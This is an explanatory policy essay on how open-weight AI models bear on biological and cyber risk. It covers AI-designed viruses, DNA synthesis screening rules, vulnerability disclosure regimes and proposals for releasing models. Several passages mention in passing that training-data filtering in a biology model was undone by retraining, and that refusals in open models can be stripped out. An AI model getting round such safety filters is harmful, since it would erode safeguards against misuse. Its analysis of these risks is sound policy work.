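On a RAND podcast (2026), Guerra distinguishes three risks. A chatbot might help someone carry out work that biologists already understand, a biological design tool might propose something that does not exist in nature, and AI could help someone get around controls on materials. Microsoft's test of DNA screening software was about the third risk.

The best-known demonstration of design came in August 2026, when Science published a study of 16 working viruses that AI had designed. All of them infect bacteria, and doctors can sometimes use such viruses to treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. Brian Hie, a Stanford researcher who had used an AI system called Evo to design a virus that attacks harmful bacteria, told the New York Times that newer versions can generate proteins that might help fight cancer but could also produce new toxins.

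The study shows that a model can propose an entire working genome, a considerable advance on proposing one protein, but not that a model can design a virus that would make people ill. Viruses that infect bacteria can be very simple, and researchers can test thousands of them safely in a dish. A human virus has to enter human cells, escape the immune system and, to cause an epidemic, spread from person to person. Tests on bacteria can't show whether a design would do any of this. The result also isn't evidence about beginners, because skilled scientists had to make the viruses and find out which ones worked.

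Evo's developers had anticipated part of the danger and, according to Maiwald and colleagues, left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of Evo 2's training data. Another team later trained Evo 2 on some of the missing genomes and improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities. It is unclear how much of the filter's effect this undid, because nobody knows how capable an unfiltered Evo 2 would have been.

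Guerra told Axios that she worries more about open tools and data from universities and research institutes than about those from drug companies, which mostly keep theirs private. Until recently, someone needed considerable training just to operate such tools. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents can handle the first steps of using them, which could reduce the expertise a person needs. They recommend testing whether agents can also complete a design, a much harder task. If agents can, an open chatbot and an open design tool may be riskier together than tests of either one alone would suggest.

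### What an open release adds

A developer deciding whether to publish a model needs to know how much the model would add to what people can already get, but much of the evidence measures something else.

| Evidence | What the researchers compared | Does it measure what an open release adds? |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Beginners in a laboratory, with hosted models or only the internet | No |
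| Zhang and colleagues | Beginners at a computer, with AI models or only the internet | No |
| RAND's open-weight tests | Open models and frontier models | Partly, by showing how close they are |
| Wallace and colleagues | A retrained open model, other open models and a hosted one | Yes for biology, but only on test questions |
| Maiwald and colleagues | The same models with and without filtering | No |
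| The 16 designed viruses | No comparison with other tools | No |

Suppose 6 percent of beginners would succeed at a dangerous task with only the internet, 8 percent with the open models already available, and 9 percent with a new one. AI as a whole adds three percentage points, but publishing the new model adds only one. A trial that compares the new model with the internet alone would measure the three-point difference and so overstate the effect of publishing the model.

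Looking only at the risk each release adds can also mislead. If ten releases each add one percentage point, the success rate rises from 8 to 18 percent, though every developer could truthfully say that its own model changed little. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend assessing a model's absolute ability as well as its marginal risk.

Hong and colleagues' trial gives a rough idea of the least that open models can now do for a beginner, but it is a poor guide to how much more they can do. It used hosted models with the safety filters off, which made them a reasonable stand-in for open models of the same ability, and by late 2026 anyone can probably download a model at least as good. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial comparing people using a new open model with people using earlier ones.

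## How cyber and biological risks are coordinated

Nobody has run the trial that would best inform a decision about an open release, so governments are making rules without it. In software, thousands of companies, volunteers and researchers repair flaws, while officials mostly list the flaws and set deadlines for fixing them. In biology there is usually no fix to distribute, so governments and suppliers try to prevent attacks, and health services respond to any that occur.

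### How software defenders share the work

The identifying number in an announcement like the one for Apache Struts comes from a catalog called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). MITRE, an American nonprofit, has run it since 1999 with US government money. Several hundred companies and other organizations can issue numbers, and together they issued about 48,000 in 2025. A shared number lets a researcher in Finland, a vendor in California and a hospital in England know that they are discussing the same flaw.

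The catalog still depends heavily on one government. In April 2025, officials extended MITRE's contract just before it was due to run out.

Coordinated disclosure is mostly a custom. In most countries no law obliges a researcher to warn the vendor before publishing a flaw, and CERT/CC can't fine a vendor that misses CERT/CC's 45-day deadline. Bounties give researchers another reason to report. HackerOne, which runs bounty programs for other organizations, said in 2025 that its clients had paid $81 million in bounties in a year.

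China is an exception. Since 2021 its rules have required vendors to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. After an Alibaba engineer privately told the volunteers who maintain Log4j about the Log4Shell flaw, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not told officials promptly. Critics of the rules fear that the state uses some of the reported flaws before anyone patches them.

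In 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began publishing a list of software flaws that attackers have already used. It had about 1,500 entries at the end of 2025, compared with more than 300,000 in CVE. Civilian federal agencies must fix each flaw on the list by a set date, typically within two or three weeks. CISA has no such power over private companies, but the list is free and makes it much easier to tell which patches are urgent. The drawback is that CISA adds a flaw only after attackers have used it against somebody.

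The European Union has gone further with its Cyber Resilience Act. Since September 11, 2026, companies that make software or connected devices for the EU market have had to report a flaw in their products within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using it. They must send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. From December 2027, they must also keep patching their products, normally for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Volunteers who give their code away, such as Log4j's maintainers, are exempt, but companies that build that code into their products are responsible for it.

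While the law was still a draft, dozens of security specialists objected that it would give officials a running list of unpatched flaws, which spies would want to steal or use. That is a serious risk, though the law covers only flaws that some attacker already knows about.

The Five Eyes statement of June 2026 warned that AI was speeding up attacks, but it was advice and gave the five governments no new power to make companies install patches. Private actors still do most of the repair, and they can start without anyone's permission. A maintainer who receives a good vulnerability report can publish a fix the next day, but nobody can make a company like Equifax find a forgotten application that needs the fix.

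### A treaty without inspectors

The main international agreement in biology is the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975. It forbids countries to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons, and nearly every country has joined. It has no inspectors, and its support office in Geneva has only a handful of staff. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

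The Soviet Union joined the treaty but secretly ran an enormous weapons program. In 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Investigators later mapped where the victims had been and found that the locations formed a line downwind of a military plant, as Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* recounts.

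Negotiators spent years on a system of inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and might expose American companies' secrets. The first objection has some force, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use much of the same equipment.

The treaty also deals mainly with governments, whereas much of the worry about AI concerns individuals and small groups, whom national law has to cover. In the United States, for example, laboratories that keep certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government, and the FBI checks the people who handle them. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, describes a July 2026 policy that also limits federal funding for certain research abroad and for dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more harmful. The White House acknowledged in the policy that stopping such research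 nationwide would require a new law, because some of it is privately funded.

### The new American rules on synthetic DNA

Companies began screening orders for synthetic DNA before any government required it. Scientists made poliovirus chemically in 2002, and by the mid-2000s private organizations had developed screening software for companies to use voluntarily, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

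A DNA supplier screens each order by comparing it with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If an order matches, the supplier checks the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. This costs money and delays orders, so a competitor that skips the checks may win the business. For that reason Gammack, in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, asks Congress to regulate his own industry. Skipping screening may please a DNA supplier's customers while endangering everyone else, whereas a software vendor that neglects a patch risks losing customers.

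The US government was slow to act on this. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days for screening rules from 2024. More than 400 days later, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) was still asking whether one existed. The White House published it on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. The table follows the summaries in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* and CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a Washington nonprofit, and CITI Program trains researchers in compliance.)

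| Question | What the policy provides |
|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research, directly or through another recipient |
| What must they do? | Buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from approved suppliers |
| What must suppliers check? | Every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of genetic code), and who the customer is |
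| What happens to suspicious orders? | Screeners report flagged orders to authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers report concerns they can't resolve |
| How long must records last? | At least eight years |
| Who checks the system? | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests the screeners, and the health department publishes a list of approved suppliers |
| What are the penalties? | Immediate loss of funding, and up to five years without any more |
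| When does it apply? | In stages, fully from October 2027 |

A benchtop synthesizer is a machine that makes DNA in the laboratory, so its owner doesn't have to order it from a company. Under the new policy, a machine must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole university, which gives it a strong reason to check what its laboratories buy.

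The largest gap is that the policy doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. According to NTI, the text calls for implementation that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but provides no way to enforce this. Suppliers with both federal and private customers may well screen all of them, because running two systems is awkward, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to follow the policy.

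*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of the report in *Science*, relays praise and criticism from three American experts. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the policy, though he thought its wording was vague in places and the minimum length left room for evasion. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy covers only new synthesizers. It encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy back the many machines already in use.

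Screening also needs constant maintenance, as the patch for AI-designed proteins showed in 2025. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio write that technical advances in the previous six months have already made it insufficient to screen only gene-length orders. They want more than 80 percent of suppliers worldwide to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They still consider benchtop machines an open problem and, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing them.

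Another of their goals is what they call strategic ambiguity: a bad actor shouldn't be able to work out which suppliers might let an order through. CISA does nearly the opposite when it publishes flaws so that everyone can fix them. Swire's hidden camera illustrates the difference, since someone who has to guess where the checks are weak may be caught in the attempt. The government's public list of approved suppliers conflicts somewhat with this goal, but a laboratory can't follow the rules without knowing which suppliers it may use.

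### Bills in Congress and rules abroad

Congress could extend screening to everyone. In January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton introduced S. 3741, which would direct the Commerce Department to make DNA suppliers screen their orders and customers. The bill would also set up a place at NIST for testing biosecurity tools and require a review of gaps in federal oversight, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the two and get the result passed early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress begins, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

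Mandatory screening of DNA orders has unusually broad support. In June, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a letter supporting it, along with Nobel laureates and DNA manufacturers, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), which helped organize the letter. The AI companies have an interest in screening, since controls on DNA orders spare them controls on their models. But it is also one of the few measures that work against someone using an open model, a stolen one or no AI at all.

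California is considering a similar bill, AB 1864. Gammack welcomes it but warns that suppliers would struggle with rules that differ from state to state, and that people could easily avoid them.

A national law also has limited reach beyond the country's borders. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules may spread anyway, because foreign suppliers would have to comply if they wanted American customers. This seems quicker than a treaty, but it wouldn't bind suppliers with no American customers. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on screening.

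### Detection, vaccines and RAND's four layers

If prevention fails, someone has to notice the outbreak. Under the International Health Regulations, a country has 48 hours to assess an unusual disease event and another 24 to tell the WHO if it might concern other countries. The EU's deadline for reporting an exploited software flaw is about the same. But a software company usually knows when it has a problem, while the first patients with a new disease may seem to have ordinary pneumonia. The WHO also can't fine a government that withholds a report to protect its trade or reputation.

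Vaccines take much longer than software patches. The first COVID-19 vaccine was approved 326 days after the virus's genome was published. CEPI, an international fund for vaccine research, wants to reduce this to 100 days by developing prototypes in advance and keeping factories ready. Those factories need funding even in years without an outbreak. In August 2025 the US health department canceled 22 projects worth nearly $500 million on mRNA vaccines, the type Moderna makes.

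RAND's August 2026 strategy starts from the view that no single safeguard will be enough. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* lists the strategy's four layers: restricting access, screening the materials an attacker would need, detecting misuse, and deterrence and response. If each layer stopped half of the attempts that reached it, one attempt in 16 would get through all four. If a developer then published the model's weights, restricting access would no longer work, and neither would detection if only the developer was monitoring for misuse. With both layers gone, one attempt in four would get through.

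The true figures are unknown, and layers can fail together, for instance if an attacker uses one stolen identity both to get a vetted account and to order DNA. The example still shows why DNA suppliers matter more after an open release. Sentinel Bio's staff are also looking at contract laboratories and other services as places to notice misuse, and want better ways to warn the police.

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) adds attribution, which means working out who was responsible. An attacker has less reason to try if he expects investigators to identify him and hospitals to limit the harm. This is more likely to deter governments than someone who doesn't care about surviving.

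Controls on biological data and models are the least developed part of the system. Britain has moved first by setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up research on medicines and vaccines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a weapon. Hindustan Times reports £100 million in government funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind plans to offer the lab trusted access to its Gemini and scientific models. The lab is part of a wider £165 million government program.

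The companies could therefore commit twice as much as the government. They know their models best, so involving them makes sense, but the lab will have to show that it can publish an unwelcome finding about a sponsor. The lab also isn't a regulator, and nothing in the announced arrangement would let it stop another company from publishing a model.

Two US bills from September 2026 would link cybersecurity and biosecurity more closely. One would make CISA responsible for protecting systems that hold genetic data, according to National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure*. This would help protect private data from theft, but it wouldn't govern which data researchers may publish or use to train an open model.

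| | Software | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Who does most of the work? | Vendors, maintainers, security companies and independent researchers | Governments, DNA suppliers, laboratories and health services |
| When do they act? | Mostly after someone finds a flaw | Before an attack, and again when people fall ill |
| What can governments enforce? | Reporting in the EU, and patching deadlines for US agencies | Rules on funding and on handling pathogens, but no treaty inspections |
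| How fast is the remedy? | Often days or weeks to write, and up to years to install | Nearly a year for the first COVID-19 vaccines, and longer to distribute |

### One set of weights with both abilities

These two systems can run side by side because a web server and a biological virus are separate things. A general-purpose AI model combines knowledge of software and biology. A hospital engineer who downloads an open model to search scanner software for flaws can't avoid downloading its knowledge of biology too.

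A hosted model avoids much of this problem. Its developer can let the engineer examine attack code while blocking dangerous biology questions, and do the reverse for a vaccine laboratory. Filters make mistakes, as Hugging Face found, but the developer can correct them. Publishing the weights gives everyone the same access, so a developer can't open a model for cyber defense and withhold it for biology unless the weights lack the hazardous biological ability.

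A release that would prevent $500 million of cyber damage would do more harm than good if it raised the chance of a pandemic costing $10 trillion by more than one in 20,000. No feasible trial could detect a change that small. The trial by Hong and colleagues could not have reliably detected even a doubling of beginners' success in the laboratory.

This arithmetic should make a developer cautious, but it can also justify almost any restriction. Someone could argue against publishing a biology textbook by multiplying a tiny, made-up probability by an enormous loss. Anyone who uses the arithmetic needs evidence that the model gives people real additional help, and must count medical research as well as patched software among the benefits.

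Removing a hazardous ability also takes more than deleting a subject from the training data. Wallace and colleagues found that web search gave their retrained model access to biology it lacked. Lee and colleagues found that AI agents can begin to operate biological design tools, which takes general skills like planning and using unfamiliar programs. The same skills make an agent good at finding software flaws. A developer could therefore filter out all virology and still release an agent that can read and understand it.

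### Proposals for releasing models

Several proposals try to get around this, and most of them include testing before release. Amodei wants tests to be mandatory for every sufficiently capable model, while *Beyond the Binary* would use the results to decide how freely a developer may publish. It makes sense to test cyber and biological capabilities separately because a model can be strong in one and weak in the other. Testers of an open model would have to remove its refusals and retrain it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, because a determined user will do the same.

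Good tests take a long time, however. Hong and colleagues' participants spent only eight weeks in the laboratory in the summer of 2025, but the results came out in February 2026. Open models have recently been only four to seven months behind the leading models on cyber tasks. A laboratory trial's results could therefore easily arrive after the model had been replaced, so in practice developers will use written questions and computer tasks, which measure only part of what an attacker needs. Small developers and universities may not be able to afford even these. The amount of testing required could depend on a model's abilities, with only an inexpensive check for less capable models, but whoever sets the threshold would have considerable power over who may publish a model.

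Delaying a release works much better for cyber than for biology. Mozilla used its months with Mythos to remove flaws from Firefox, and those flaws will stay fixed whatever happens next. A six-month delay for biology protects people only if someone uses it to prepare effective defenses, such as better screening or a stockpile of broad antiviral drugs. The H5N1 delay gave people time to think but didn't produce a vaccine. Commey's defender-first window followed by public release should therefore be applied to biology only after asking what defenders would finish in the meantime.

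Resolving the conflict requires changing the weights themselves, and filtering the training data is the only one of these proposals that would do so. Maiwald and colleagues showed that a skilled person can undo the filtering for very little money. Filtering could also take useful knowledge away from scientists, unless the developer gives vetted laboratories the complete model. The developer or a government would then decide who counts as a scientist, and a laboratory in Nairobi might wait a long time for approval, as it would with Glasswing.

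Khawam thinks export controls can work only at the right chokepoints, and a public download page isn't one. American export law generally leaves out published material. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted open ones, and the Trump administration dropped the rule that May. The same problem arose in the 1990s, when the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. Supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code as a book, exported the book legally and scanned it abroad, and by 2000 the government had largely abandoned the controls.

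Controls on advanced chips are more practical because a government can stop a shipment. They may slow the training of foreign models and make those models more expensive to run at scale. But chip controls can't target a single subject either, so they hold back medical research and cyber defense along with everything else. They also do nothing about weights that people have already downloaded.

The Manhattan Institute proposes giving developers antitrust protection if they publish independently evaluated open models on a schedule. This would give developers a reason to cooperate, and it addresses the complaint that restrictions leave the market to Chinese models. But an evaluator who finds a serious biological risk a week before the deadline will be under pressure to call it acceptable, so the plan would need to let developers miss a date without losing their legal protection. Antitrust protection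 would also let the largest companies coordinate more closely, which many supporters of open models fear.

### What Washington and Beijing require

None of these proposals would do much about biological misuse if a comparable foreign model were available without conditions. In July 2025 the Trump administration encouraged American open models in its AI Action Plan and asked CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese ones. CAISI has since tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, but only after their release, and it can't stop anyone from downloading them. Neither the White House's voluntary vetting plan nor the disclosure rule officials were discussing would require anyone to test a Chinese model for biological risk.

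China's government also promotes open models. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 called for more international sharing through open-source communities. Two months later, officials backed a second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the risks of AI. The framework also warns that flaws in an open model can carry over to everything built on it, and that criminals can misuse such models.

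The two governments therefore recognize some of the same dangers. But the Chinese framework is guidance and doesn't require companies to measure biological uplift before publishing weights. An American law requiring such tests would have covered gpt-oss and Muse Glimmer, but it would not have stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3 in China, or Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3, unless Chinese regulators had asked for the same tests.
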